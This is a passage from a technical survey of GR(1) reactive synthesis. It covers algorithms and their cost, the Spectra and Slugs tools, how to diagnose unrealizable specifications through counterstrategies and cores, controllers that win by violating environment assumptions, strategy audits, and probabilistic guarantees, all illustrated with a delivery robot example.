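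The move from D to J counts as waiting if the door is shut, because both states joined in round 2. If the door is open and the robot is not yet at the goal, its next move must lead to a state from an earlier round. The robot therefore makes progress each time the door is open, and it needs only finitely many such steps to reach the goal.

The round numbers do not bound the delivery time, because the door may stay shut for any finite number of steps. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, use a related measure called the reactive distance, which counts the waiting phases, and the transitions between them, that a controller may need before it can force the current goal. The algorithm computes this distance while solving the game.

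The saved sets often allow more than one move. The controller sees the door's new setting before it moves, so it may also keep the robot at the dock whenever that setting is shut. When the new setting is open, it must send the robot to the junction. The robot can therefore stay at the dock forever only if the door stays shut forever.

If there are several goals, the controller also needs a counter that records which one it is pursuing. Each time the controller reaches goal j, the counter advances to goal j + 1, and after the last goal it returns to the first. The environment's variables, the controller's variables and the counter together determine the controller's state, so a controller for a game with N states and n goals needs at most nN states.

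Bloem and colleagues used the method to synthesize an arbiter for a bus on a computer chip. The arbiter decides which of several devices, called masters, may send data. It served the masters in turn. Nobody had specified this order, but it follows from how the counter cycles through the goals.

### What it costs

Let N be the number of states and T the number of moves between them. Published figures for the running time differ because they measure different things.

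| Cost, up to a constant factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| nmN³ | symbolic steps, if each inner loop restarts from scratch |
| nmN² | symbolic steps, if the loops reuse earlier results |
| nmNT | time for an algorithm that handles states one by one |

A symbolic step computes Cpre for a whole set of states at once. Programs usually store such sets as binary decision diagrams, graphs that can represent some very large sets compactly. The time for one step depends on the size of these diagrams, so the number of steps alone does not determine the running time.

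*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) gives the cubic figure, while *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) gives a quadratic number of Cpre computations. Bloem and colleagues explain that three nested loops of up to N rounds each give the cubic bound, and that starting each loop from an earlier approximation reduces it to a quadratic one. They add that earlier versions of their work overstated the complexity. The third figure can also be cubic, since T can be as large as N².

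All these figures are polynomial in the number of states, but designers write specifications with variables, and v Boolean variables give N = 2ᵛ states. The bound of nmN² steps then becomes nm·4ᵛ, exponential in v. This is why *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) can call GR(1) synthesis polynomial in the size of the game while Ehlers and Raman call it singly exponential.

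Synthesis for full temporal logic takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula in the worst case. For n = 10, the single exponential 4ⁿ is about a million, while the double exponential 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits.

For the bus arbiter, synthesis took a few seconds with two masters, about an hour and a half with ten, and 21 hours with twelve. The program spent most of this time building the strategy and only a small part computing the winning region. With ten masters, the resulting circuit was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one.

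Synthesis can be much easier for a small robot. Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, specified a forklift with 23 Boolean variables, which allow about 8 million states. An ordinary laptop took 0.2 seconds to establish that a controller existed and another 1.8 seconds to build one with 3,412 states.

Because the outer loop only removes states, a program can also stop early and declare the specification unrealizable as soon as a required starting state is removed. *Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (Firman, Maoz and Ringert, 2017) gives an example with a counter that can take values up to 10,000, where this check reduces the number of rounds from about 5,000 to two.

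### Spectra and Slugs

Spectra is a specification language with a set of tools for GR(1) synthesis. Tel Aviv University offers it as an add-on to the Eclipse programming environment (*Spectra Language and Spectra Tools*). Maoz and Ringert (2019) explain in *Spectra* that the designer declares which variables belong to the environment and which to the system. Each assumption or guarantee starts with a keyword: "ini" for an initial condition, "trans" for a safety rule on steps, and "alwEv" (always eventually) for a recurring condition. Spectra also provides ready-made patterns, such as "every request leads to a response", and translates them into GR(1) by adding variables.

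The main example is a forklift. One of its informal requirements is "Always keep on delivering cargo", but the formal goal is that, infinitely often, the forklift drops its cargo, the emergency switch is on, or a low obstacle is in the way. Maoz and Ringert weakened the requirement because a blocked forklift cannot deliver. But if someone presses the emergency switch once a day forever, the forklift satisfies this goal without making any deliveries.

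The safety rules can also be incomplete. One synthesized controller destroyed the forklift's lifting mechanism by trying to lift cargo when the forklift was already carrying some. Maoz and Ringert then added a rule forbidding this.

Slugs is a stand-alone GR(1) synthesis tool that also uses binary decision diagrams. Ehlers and Raman extended it to generate reports on a specification automatically, including a check of whether the strict reading makes a difference.

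### Other liveness requirements

The standard GR(1) algorithm does not work if even one requirement is outside the GR(1) form, such as FG *stable*, meaning that from some point on the robot stays in a stable zone forever. The designer then has to use a tool for full temporal logic, which is often much slower because it does not exploit the parts of the specification that are still in GR(1) form.

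*Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (Ehlers and Khalimov, 2024) presents a method that accepts any temporal-logic formula as the liveness part. As in GR(1), the safety rules define a game that the program stores symbolically. The program translates the liveness formula into an automaton and then into a chain of simpler automata, each of which accepts a subset of the traces that the previous one accepts. A trace satisfies the formula exactly when an even number of automata in the chain, possibly zero, accept it.

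For a GR(1) formula, the chain has two sets. The first contains the traces on which some goal holds only finitely often, and the second contains the traces in the first set on which some assumption also holds only finitely often. A trace violates the specification if it is in the first set but not the second. All other traces satisfy it, either because every goal holds infinitely often or because some assumption does not.

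The program turns the chain into a fixed-point formula and evaluates it on the game. For a GR(1) specification, the result is essentially the same three nested loops as before. The chain depends only on which traces are acceptable, so the method is also efficient for formulas that are equivalent to a GR(1) formula but written differently.

Ehlers and Khalimov tested a prototype on 80 realizable specifications, with a time limit of one hour. The specifications included bus arbiters, lifts and a robot that carries packages across a grid with doors and a moving obstacle. Some were in GR(1) form and others went slightly beyond it. The prototype was faster than Strix, a leading tool for full temporal logic that works by listing the game's states explicitly. The largest arbiter has 77 Boolean variables, so its game could have up to 2⁷⁷ states. The prototype was roughly ten times faster than the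 usual approach of computing with the first automaton directly.

On the GR(1) specifications, the prototype solved the games about as fast as Slugs, but translating the formula could take much longer than solving the game. For a lift with 20 floors, translation took 650 of 670 seconds. The prototype only determines whether a controller exists, and Ehlers and Khalimov leave constructing one to future work.

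## Why some specifications have no controller, and how to find the cause

If the GR(1) algorithm finds that a required starting state is outside the winning region, the designer learns that no controller exists, but not which part of the specification to change. The right change depends on how the specification fails.

### Unsatisfiable, unrealizable and jointly unrealizable

*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (Alur, Moarref and Topcu, 2013) calls a specification unsatisfiable if no trace satisfies it, whatever the controller and the environment do. A specification is unrealizable if the environment can prevent every controller from meeting it. An unsatisfiable specification is always unrealizable, but many unrealizable ones are satisfiable. Sometimes the safety part and the liveness part are each realizable alone, but no controller can meet both.

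| Failure | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | stay at the dock forever, and be at the goal infinitely often | the robot cannot be in two places at once |
| Satisfiable but unrealizable | the delivery task, with no assumption about the door | D, J, G, D, J, G, … is a good trace, but the door may stay shut forever |
| Jointly unrealizable safety and liveness | the delivery task, if the pit has a ramp up to the goal | the robot can avoid the pit or keep delivering, but cannot guarantee both |

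As with a single delivery, the ramp lets the robot either stay safe at the dock or deliver by taking the shortcut. It cannot guarantee both, because the environment can keep the door shut and send the robot through the pit on every trip. Dropping the rule against entering the pit would make the task realizable with the ramp, but not for the original robot, which can never leave the pit once it falls in and so cannot guarantee repeated deliveries.

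The ramp task is still satisfiable, since the door might open. If the controller makes every move itself, a conflict of this kind makes the specification unsatisfiable. This happens, for example, in a graph where the only route to the target runs through the hazard.

A designer can distinguish these cases by solving modified versions of the game:

1. Let the controller choose the environment's moves too. If it still cannot win, the specification is unsatisfiable.
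2. Restore the environment and remove the recurring goals. If no controller exists, the safety rules alone are unrealizable. Adding recurring assumptions cannot help, because their failure excuses the controller only from its recurring goals.
3. Put the goals back and remove the safety rule under suspicion, such as "never P". If a controller now exists, that rule conflicts with the rest of the specification.

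### Counterstrategies

A specification is unrealizable when every controller violates it under some behavior of the environment, but different controllers might fail under different behaviors. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) gives an unrealizable formula with an infinite set of such counterexamples.

In the game between the controller and the environment, one player always has a winning strategy, a property called determinacy. So if no controller can satisfy the specification, the environment has a single strategy, called a counterstrategy, that defeats every controller. A program finds the counterstrategy by solving the same game for the environment.

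A counterstrategy has to respect the assumptions about the environment. Under the strict reading of GR(1), it makes the controller fail at least one of its three obligations, according to *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*.

For the original delivery robot, with no assumption about the door, the environment can use this counterstrategy:

| Robot's position | Environment's choice | What the robot can do |
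|---|---|---|
| D | keep the door shut | wait, or go to J or S |
| J | keep the door shut | try to cross and fail, or go to D or T |
| S | send the robot to the pit | nothing, and the controller has broken "never P" |
| T | keep the door shut | nothing, and no delivery can follow |

The robot either falls into the pit or spends the whole run at D, J and T without making a delivery, and the environment breaks no rules in either case.

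The usual assumption about the door rules out this counterstrategy, but so would assuming that the shortcut always leads to the goal. The counterstrategy shows which environment behaviors it relies on, but the designer has to judge which of them are unrealistic.

Ruling out one counterstrategy may leave another. In an example that Alur and colleagues discuss, the environment controls the signals "request" and "clear", and the controller controls "grant" and "valid". The controller must eventually answer every request with a grant, and must give a valid grant infinitely often. It may not give a grant in the step right after a clear or a grant, and "valid" must be off whenever "clear" is on. The environment wins by keeping "request" and "clear" on forever.

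Their algorithm proposes the assumption that "request" is off infinitely often. This excludes that counterstrategy, but the environment can still win by leaving "clear" on and varying "request". Assuming that "clear" is off infinitely often is not enough either. If "clear" alternates between on and off, any grant is invalid while "clear" is on, and grants are forbidden while it is off because "clear" was on one step earlier. The controller needs "clear" to be off for two steps in a row, infinitely often.

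### Making counterstrategies readable

Counterstrategies for larger specifications can be very hard to understand. When Maoz and Ringert developed their Lego forklift, they often found the cause of a failure by playing the forklift's moves against a computed counterstrategy. But for one version, the code generated for the counterstrategy was too large to compile. Spectra can now produce a much smaller symbolic summary, annotated with conditions that show how the environment wins.

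Ehlers and Raman instead produce a table with one column per step, which leaves open any value that depends on the other player's choices. In their example, a robot must be in a certain area at every fourth request, but the designer wrote the rule for the request counter incorrectly, so the counter overflows instead of returning to zero. The table shows a request on every second step and the counter rising from 0 to 3, after which the controller breaks a safety rule. The robot's position is open at every step after the start, which suggests that the fault is unrelated to its movements.

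In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) search for the shortest sequence of environment moves that forces a violation. In one of their examples, the environment picks a whole number x at each step and the controller answers with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is 2 or more, the current y must be below x. The environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, because the second y would have to be a whole number strictly between 1 and 2.

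That sequence works whatever the controller does, but often the environment has to react to the controller's moves. Finding a reactive strategy takes much longer. With the faster of the paper's two methods, searching up to 100 steps for a fixed sequence took 8 to 14 seconds, after a few seconds of preparation. Searching up to 10 steps for a reactive strategy took about 6 to 90 minutes.

The two searches can expose different mistakes. For a drone in wind, the fixed sequence showed that the specification allowed gusts too strong for any controller. Under the reactive strategy, the wind pushed the drone the other way after it had recovered from one gust, which showed that the specification allowed the wind to reverse unrealistically fast.

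These searches only cover safety specifications, so they could not explain why a robot that waits at the dock fails its delivery task.

A counterstrategy can come from a source other than a game solver, as long as a program can check it. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), reasoning models write either a controller or an environment strategy as a circuit description, and a model checker verifies it against every possible run. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of 1,586 temporal-logic competition benchmarks on its first attempt, 752 of them by writing an environment strategy that proves no controller exists. With two rounds of feedback from the model checker, it solved 1,467, compared with 1,297 for the best dedicated tool.

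### Unrealizable cores

An unrealizable core is a set of guarantees that no controller can meet together, but removing any one of them makes the rest realizable. The search for cores in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2021) relies on the fact that adding guarantees to an unrealizable specification can never make it realizable.

The simplest method removes each guarantee in turn and checks whether the remaining ones are still unrealizable together. If so, it leaves the guarantee out. Otherwise, it puts the guarantee back. One pass is enough because if removing a guarantee makes the set realizable, removing others as well keeps it realizable.

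For the original robot with no assumption about the door, the method gives:

| Guarantee removed | Are the rest realizable? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| start at the dock | no, the robot cannot win from any state | leave out |
| never enter the pit | no, the environment can still prevent deliveries | leave out |
| obey the table of moves | yes, the robot could simply stay at G | put back |
| be at the goal infinitely often | yes, the robot can stay at the dock | put back |

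The core consists of the table of moves and the recurring goal. If the pit has a ramp, the core also includes "never enter the pit". A core contains only guarantees, so the designer needs the counterstrategy to see that an assumption about the door is missing.

This method solves n games for n guarantees. Delta debugging, a general technique for finding small causes of failure, tests whole groups of guarantees at a time. The number of checks grows logarithmically with n in the best case but quadratically in the worst. Maoz and Shalom's algorithm, QuickCore, also has a quadratic worst case, but it saves time by reducing the recurring goals first, since games with fewer goals are usually faster to solve. It then reduces the safety rules and finally the initial conditions, which need only one more computation of the winning region.

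A specification can have several cores. One example is a lift that serves three floors. It must start on the first floor, visit every floor infinitely often, answer every request and never go up unless someone has pressed a button. If nobody presses a button, the lift never leaves the first floor. One core consists of the starting floor, the rule about going up and the goal of visiting the second floor. The starting floor is part of this core because a lift that started on the second floor could stay there. The specification has five other cores, and all six contain the rule about going up.

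To make a specification realizable by removing guarantees, the designer has to remove at least one from every core. This is also enough, because if the remaining guarantees were still unrealizable, they would contain a core that the designer had missed. Some automatic repair methods start from this observation. In the lift example, removing the rule about going up is enough.

Maoz and Shalom's second algorithm, Punch, finds all the cores. It finds one core, removes each of its guarantees in turn, and looks for further cores among the remaining guarantees. The number of cores can be exponential in the number of guarantees, but finding the guarantees that all cores share requires only one core and one further check for each guarantee in it.

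They tested the algorithms on specifications for Lego robots that third-year computer science students had written.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Unrealizable specifications | 40 of 227 |
| Typical core size | about 5 of 25 guarantees |
| Specifications with more than one core | 28 of 40 |
| Specifications with at least 50 cores | 5 of 40 |
| Specifications for which Punch found all cores within 10 minutes | 36 of 40 |

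On the student specifications where delta debugging took over 100 seconds, QuickCore took about 1.5% as long on average. Punch found all the cores within the time limit for at most six of the 30 artificially enlarged hardware specifications.

The students had never written such specifications before, so the numbers may not apply to professional engineers. Maoz and Shalom also did not test whether cores help people find mistakes. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* reports that the available implementation of Punch may return sets that are not minimal, so a reported core can include guarantees that do not contribute to the conflict.

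### The usual causes

Four mistakes account for many unrealizable specifications.

| Cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing recurring assumption | the door may stay shut forever | fix the door open and solve again |
| Safety rule that cuts off the goal | the only reliable route to G goes through the pit | remove the rule and solve again |
| Deadline that is too short | the door may stay shut for longer than the deadline allows | extend the deadline and solve again |
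| Missing information | the robot must choose between two doors before it sees which is open | let the controller see the doors first and solve again |

Alur and colleagues write that inadequate assumptions are often the reason a specification has no controller, because designers usually have only a rough model of the environment. Ehlers and Raman suggest locating the problem by holding one input constant at a time. If the robot's task is still unrealizable with the door held shut but realizable with it held open, the designer should check the assumptions about the door.

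Safety rules caused many of the failures in the forklift project. Maoz and Ringert often forgot to include alternatives in a rule, which left the forklift with no legal move in some situations.

Missing information can be hard to notice because the same rules may be realizable if the controller moves after the environment and unrealizable if it moves first. Ehlers and Raman describe a robot that patrols five regions and must have its camera on exactly when it senses a person. The robot can choose its next region before reading the sensor, but if it also had to set the camera before the reading, the environment could always make that setting wrong.

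### How a stricter safety rule can empty the winning region

Making a safety rule for the controller stricter can never enlarge the winning region, because any strategy that meets the stricter specification also meets the original one.

The loss can be anything from nothing to the entire region. Suppose the door is open infinitely often, so the delivery robot's winning region is initially {D, J, G}.

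| Added rule | New winning region |
|---|---|
| never enter T | {D, J, G} |
| never be at J while the door is shut | D and G with either door setting, and J with the door open |
| never be at J | empty |

Under the rule in the middle row, the robot can wait at the dock until the door opens, then go to J and cross. If the robot may never be at J, its only other route is the shortcut, where the environment can send it into the pit. G is then no longer winning either, because it leads only to D, and the robot cannot guarantee another delivery from D. With a recurring goal, every winning state depends on the robot's ability to complete the loop again, so blocking one unavoidable state leaves no winning states. If the goal were a single delivery, G would still be winning.

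A small change in a number can have the same effect. Suppose a robot 60 centimetres wide must pass through a doorway 1 metre wide to reach its goal. It can do so if the required clearance is 20 centimetres on each side, but not if it is 21.

The safe set may not show this. If the robot must never enter P or J, its safe set is still {D, G, T}.

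## Controllers that win by breaking the environment's assumptions

A specification can also be realizable for the wrong reason. The delivery robot's requirement GF *open* → GF *goal* holds vacuously if the door does not keep opening, because its left side is then false. The robot can therefore satisfy the requirement without delivering, by making sure the door does not keep opening.

Suppose the robot can also take a "lock" action at the dock, after which the door stays shut forever. If it locks the door and then waits at the dock, it never enters the pit and never makes a delivery. It still meets its specification, because the door is not open infinitely often.

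The GR(1) algorithm can produce a controller that locks the door even when the robot has another winning move. Once the door is locked and shut, the robot can wait forever while the assumption fails, so the middle loop adds the locked dock to its set in round 1, together with the goal. It adds the junction in round 2. If the robot is at the dock and the door has just shut, locking it leads to a round 1 state, while going to the junction leads to a round 2 state. A program that always picks the move with the lowest round number will lock the door. Even the trap T is in the winning region when the door is locked, because the specification then no longer requires a delivery.

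Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare a controller that wins this way to a coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player.

The strict reading of GR(1) prevents only some of these cases. In another of their examples, the environment must make requests infinitely often but cannot repeat a request until it gets a grant. A controller that never grants anything makes it impossible for the environment to meet both assumptions. If each grant is due one step after the request, this controller breaks a safety rule before the environment does, so the strict reading rules it out. The strict reading allows the same controller if grants are only due eventually, because it then never breaks a safety rule, and it allows locking the door for the same reason.

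This also happens by accident. An early specification for the Lego forklift assumed that the station sensor's reading does not change while the forklift stands still, and that driving forward eventually takes it out of a station. Maoz and Ringert found that their synthesized forklift would drive forward in a station and, if it was still there one step later, stop forever. The sensor's reading then could not change, so the assumption about leaving failed. They found the cause because their tool labelled each of the controller's transitions with its purpose, such as preventing an assumption from holding. That controller had 80 states, and later ones were too large to inspect by hand.

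### Testing a specification

A specification is well-separated if the controller can never force the environment to break its assumptions. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli introduced the term in 2010. To test for it, a program changes the controller's half of the specification and solves the game again:

1. Keep all the assumptions about the environment.
2. Drop the controller's initial condition and safety rules.
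3. Replace its recurring goals with "false", which no state satisfies.

The controller cannot meet the new goal, so it can win only by making an assumption fail. If it wins from at least one state that the environment can reach under its own rules, the specification is not well-separated.

The delivery robot wins this modified game from the dock if it has the lock action. Without the lock action, the environment can open the door at any step no matter what the robot does, so the specification is well-separated.

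Maoz and Ringert report that specifications often fail this test. Their Spectra tools can run it, compute a strategy that forces the environment to violate its assumptions, and find a minimal set of assumptions that causes the failure.

The designer can then rewrite those assumptions. For the robot, it is enough to assume that the door is *open or locked* infinitely often. Locking the door then satisfies the assumption, so the robot would still have to make its deliveries but could not. The algorithm therefore avoids locking the door. The final forklift specification has similar exceptions. One assumption is that turning or backing up eventually clears the distance sensors, unless the forklift stops or drives forward.

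### Keeping the assumptions attainable

Synthesis can also look for a controller that does not exploit the weakness. Bloem and colleagues describe three conditions from earlier work:

- A **best-effort** system makes the assumptions fail only if no system that achieves the guarantees could have kept them possible from that point.
- An **assumption-preserving** system never prevents the environment from meeting its assumptions.
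- **Assumption compatibility** requires that the environment be able to meet its assumptions whatever the controller does. A program can check this by swapping the two players' roles.

A robot that locks the door is not even best-effort, since it could have gone to the junction without locking it. A robot that never uses the lock is assumption-preserving, but compatibility still fails because the lock exists. Bloem and colleagues consider compatibility a rather strong condition.

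In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) add a requirement to the GR(1) algorithm that is similar to assumption preservation. The strategy must be non-conflicting, which means that after every finite run that follows it, the environment can still meet all its recurring assumptions.

In one example, a robot and a moving obstacle share a maze with three columns and two rows. The robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and the specification assumes that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. Walls force both to pass through the middle column. The standard algorithm in Slugs produced a controller that makes the robot wait until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then enter the lower left corner and stay there forever. The obstacle can then never visit that corner again, which violates the assumption and leaves the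 robot with no further obligations. The non-conflicting strategy lets the obstacle pass before the robot continues to its own goal.

A designer cannot get this behavior by adding another temporal formula. If the obstacle never reaches its corner, the robot may have blocked it, or the obstacle may have stayed away on its own. A single trace does not always show which, because the answer depends on what else could have happened under the same strategy.

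The new algorithm therefore changes the rule for waiting. For one goal g and one assumption a, the winning region is

νZ. μY. νX. μW. [ (g ∩ Cpre(Z)) ∪ Cpre(Y) ∪ (¬a ∩ Pre(W) ∩ Cpre(W ∪ (X \ a))) ],

where Pre(W) contains the states from which at least one move, by either player, leads into W. The standard algorithm lets the controller wait wherever it can keep a false. The added loop, W, accepts a waiting state only if some sequence of moves leads from it to the goal or to a state from an earlier round. No such sequence starts at the locked dock, so that state never joins.

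The proof that the strategy is non-conflicting also requires every play that meets all the goals infinitely often to meet the assumptions. If such a play can violate an assumption, the designer can add that assumption to the controller's goals. This does not change the controller's obligations, because it has to meet its goals only when the assumptions hold. The delivery robot needs this step, since it could deliver through the shortcut forever while the door stays shut.

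The bound on the number of symbolic steps is the same as for standard GR(1) synthesis, up to a constant factor. For a version that handles states one by one, the bound is worse than the standard bound by a factor of the number of states. In practice, the symbolic version was slower than standard synthesis and produced much larger strategies.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard strategy | Non-conflicting strategy |
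|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

All the standard strategies in the table block the obstacle, and blocking takes few states. For a fairer comparison, Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot so that the robot could not block it. In the 3 × 20 maze, the standard strategy then had 3,926 states and a time of 37 seconds, compared with 6,000 states and 163 seconds for the non-conflicting strategy.

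Non-conflictingness guarantees only that the environment has some way to meet its assumptions, and a real environment may be unable to use it. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that has to return to the lower left corner to recharge before it can go to the upper right. Their robot leaves the path to the upper right open, but the obstacle can't use it because the robot blocks its return to the lower left.

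*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) also synthesizes controllers that leave the environment able to satisfy every assumption, and presents faster ways to detect specifications that are not well-separated.

### Retries that a controller can abandon

A specification can let the controller break the environment's assumptions even when none of the available actions obviously does so. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) found this in a pipeline that builds robot supervisors, described in *Realizability Is Not Enough*. The designer lists the robot's capabilities, such as moving, grabbing and placing, and the software generates a GR(1) specification. Slugs then synthesizes a supervisor that decides which capability to use next, and the software converts the supervisor into a state machine that runs on ROS 2, a widely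 used robotics framework.

At each step the supervisor activates one capability, and at the next step the environment reports that it completed or failed. An environment that always reports failure could block any task, so the specification has to deal with retries. Conner and colleagues compare two ways of doing this:

- **Fair-Outcome** adds an assumption for each capability that can fail: GF(*active* → X *completed*).
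- **System-Goal** adds no assumption. It weakens the supervisor's own requirement to GF(*goal* ∨ *failure*), so the supervisor must infinitely often either reach the goal or see a capability fail.

Fair-Outcome is meant to ensure that repeated attempts eventually succeed, but its formula doesn't guarantee this. In several of the models, the supervisor has to log each failed move before it can try again. Moving is not active during the logging step, so *active* → X *completed* holds vacuously. The environment can therefore make every move fail and still satisfy the assumption, so the specification is unrealizable.

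The natural fix is to add a "pending" flag, which switches on when the supervisor activates a capability and switches off only when the capability completes. The assumption becomes GF(*pending* → X *completed*), which the logging steps no longer satisfy. But the supervisor can choose not to retry after a failure, which leaves the flag on forever. The environment can report completion only for an active capability, so it can no longer satisfy the assumption, and the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal.

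In one of the models, a simulated robot has to bring butter and bread from the kitchen to the dining table. One synthesized strategy contains a cycle of three states in which the supervisor repeatedly activates "place" but never "move". The flag for moving stays on, none of the three states counts as finished, and no transition leaves the cycle. The strategy has twelve such traps. Conner and colleagues ran 44 trials of this model with the pending flag, covering two encodings and 22 variable orderings, and every strategy contained a trap.

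Adding a goal that required the supervisor to keep retrying pending capabilities did not remove the trap, because breaking the assumption releases the supervisor from both the new goal and the old one. Under the strict reading, a safety rule about retries would not have this weakness.

System-Goal avoids the problem because the environment, not the supervisor, decides whether a capability fails. It guarantees that the supervisor reaches the goal infinitely often (a finished task counts as staying at the goal), but only if the number of failures is finite. If failures go on forever, they satisfy the requirement by themselves, even if some attempts succeed in between.

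Conner and colleagues made six comparisons in four domains. The table shows System-Goal results without the pending flag and Fair-Outcome results both with and without it.

| Model | System-Goal | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine that never fails | executable | executable | executable |
| Coffee machine that can fail | executable | executable | executable |
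| River-crossing puzzle | executable | unrealizable | executable |
| Butter and bread, no doors | executable | unrealizable | trap |
| Butter and bread, with closed containers | executable | unrealizable | trap |
| Quadcopter | executable | executable | trap |

Only System-Goal without the flag gave executable controllers in all six comparisons under both encodings. With the flag, one System-Goal run did not finish within ten hours, so its result is unknown. The Fair-Outcome results for the model with closed containers cover only one encoding because the runs under the other encoding also did not finish. Fair-Outcome works for the coffee machine without the flag because the supervisor can retry with no logging step in between. Fair-Outcome works for the quadcopter because a mission that ends in a reported failure also counts as reaching the goal.

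The one-hot encoding uses a separate Boolean variable for each capability, while the enumerated encoding stores the number of the active capability in binary. For the quadcopter's 51 capabilities, this reduces the number of variables from 51 to six. With System-Goal and no flag, the enumerated encoding was faster in five of the six comparisons. The largest difference was for the model with closed containers, where checking realizability took about four minutes instead of seven hours, though each encoding was run only once. The exception was the river-crossing puzzle, which took 91 milliseconds with the enumerated encoding and 54 with the one-hot encoding. The traps appeared under both encodings.

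### Auditing the finished controller

Because a realizable specification can still produce a trap, the pipeline audits each strategy before turning it into a state machine. The auditor follows every transition that the strategy allows and looks for three kinds of defect:

- **Protocol violations**, such as two capabilities active at once, or an activation without exactly one outcome at the next step.
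- **Deadlocks**, which are states with no next state.
- **Goal-unreachable traps**, which are cycles from which no path leads to a cycle containing the goal.

To find traps, the auditor groups the states into strongly connected components, sets in which every state can reach every other. It then checks which components have a path to one where the goal can be reached repeatedly. Conner and colleagues prove that, if there are no deadlocks, this finds a trap exactly when the strategy can reach a state from which it can no longer reach such a component. In their experiments, search time grows linearly with the number of states and transitions. The pipeline stops if the auditor finds a defect. If the auditor runs out of time, the pipeline may continue for testing but marks the result as incomplete.

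The audit would catch the delivery robot that locks the door, because no path leads from the locked dock to the goal, but it would miss some other controllers that break assumptions. Suppose the specification also assumes that a cleaning robot regularly gets through a corridor. A delivery robot that blocks the corridor but still delivers whenever the door opens would pass the audit, even though its strategy fails the non-conflicting condition.

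A well-separation test can reject specifications whose controllers do no harm. The butter-and-bread model assumes that the robot never carries two items at once, and the supervisor has a rule against grabbing an item while carrying another. The test drops the supervisor's rules, so it finds that two grabs in a row would break the assumption, even though the real supervisor can never make them. Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption to restrict the next state instead of the current one. In seven paired runs, this removed the false alarm without changing any strategy. Five of the seven specifications became well-separated. The other two, which used Fair-Outcome with the flag, still failed the test and produced traps.

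| Remedy | What it promises | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Well-separated specification | no controller can force an assumption to fail | the test may reject a harmless specification |
| Non-conflicting synthesis | the environment can always still meet its assumptions | the environment may be unable to use the option left open |
| Strategy audit | the goal stays reachable from every state of this controller | the controller may never reach the goal, or may block an assumption |

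Every trap in the study came from a specification that was not well-separated, but several such specifications gave controllers that passed the audit. Conner and colleagues leave open whether a well-separated specification can ever produce a trap.

Like a robot that waits at the dock, a strategy can stay in a cycle forever and still pass the audit if the cycle has an exit that leads to the goal.

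Conner and colleagues also flew a quadcopter through a course of gates more than a dozen times, using System-Goal supervisors in both encodings. On several flights the drone briefly lost position tracking and aborted its trajectory. Each time they observed this, the supervisor logged the failure and had the drone land and disarm, as the audited strategy prescribed. The flights show that the state machine can carry out its recovery plan on real hardware, but not how reliably, because the researchers did not record success rates. Passing the audit also did not mean that the drone would complete its course, because the audit counted a reported failure as an acceptable end.

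## Guarantees when the environment is random rather than hostile

Suppose the door opens with probability 0.2 at each step, independently of the past, instead of being controlled by an opponent. The delivery robot goes to J and tries to cross until it succeeds. The probability that it is still waiting after n tries is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.11 after ten tries and 0.01 after twenty. This probability approaches zero as n grows, so the robot gets through almost surely (with probability 1), after five tries on average. The same is true of every later delivery, so the robot almost surely makes infinitely many deliveries, and the specification no longer needs an assumption about the door.

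In a Markov decision process (MDP), the controller chooses the actions and their outcomes are random. A stochastic game also includes an opponent.

### Sure and almost-sure guarantees

*Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012) distinguishes sure winning, almost-sure winning and positive winning, which requires only that the probability of success be above zero. A sure guarantee covers every possible trace, while an almost-sure guarantee may leave out a set of traces whose total probability is zero. The trace D, J, J, J, … belongs to such a set because every step in it is possible, but the probability that the door stays shut forever is 0.

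The table shows what the robot can guarantee from the dock if the door is random and the shortcut is still hostile.

| Task | Surely? | Almost surely? |
|---|---|---|
| never enter the pit | yes | yes |
| deliver once | no | yes |
| deliver forever, and never enter the pit | no | yes |
| deliver within ten steps | no | no, the best probability is 0.87 |

Randomness does not make a safety property easier to guarantee with probability one. Any violation shows after finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability, so a strategy that is almost surely safe is surely safe. The same holds for deadlines such as "deliver within ten steps", which are also safety properties.

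### Why randomness acts as fairness

In *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness*, Banerjee, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) label some of the environment's moves "live". If a play visits a live move's starting state infinitely often, the environment must take that move infinitely often. They show that replacing every random choice with an environment choice whose moves are all live does not change the almost-sure winning region.

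A live move guarantees less than a random one. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a random choice between two moves almost surely produces every finite pattern infinitely often, while a fair environment may just alternate between them. In the earlier case where crossing requires the door to be open for two steps in a row, a fair door can therefore keep the robot out forever, while the random door is open twice in a row after 30 steps on average. Replacing random moves with live ones still works if the model has a separate state for "open for one step so far", because that state has its own live move to "open for two steps".

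The change to the algorithm is small. For a recurring goal g, the winning region is

νZ. μY. [ (g ∩ Cpre(Z)) ∪ Apre(Z, Y) ],

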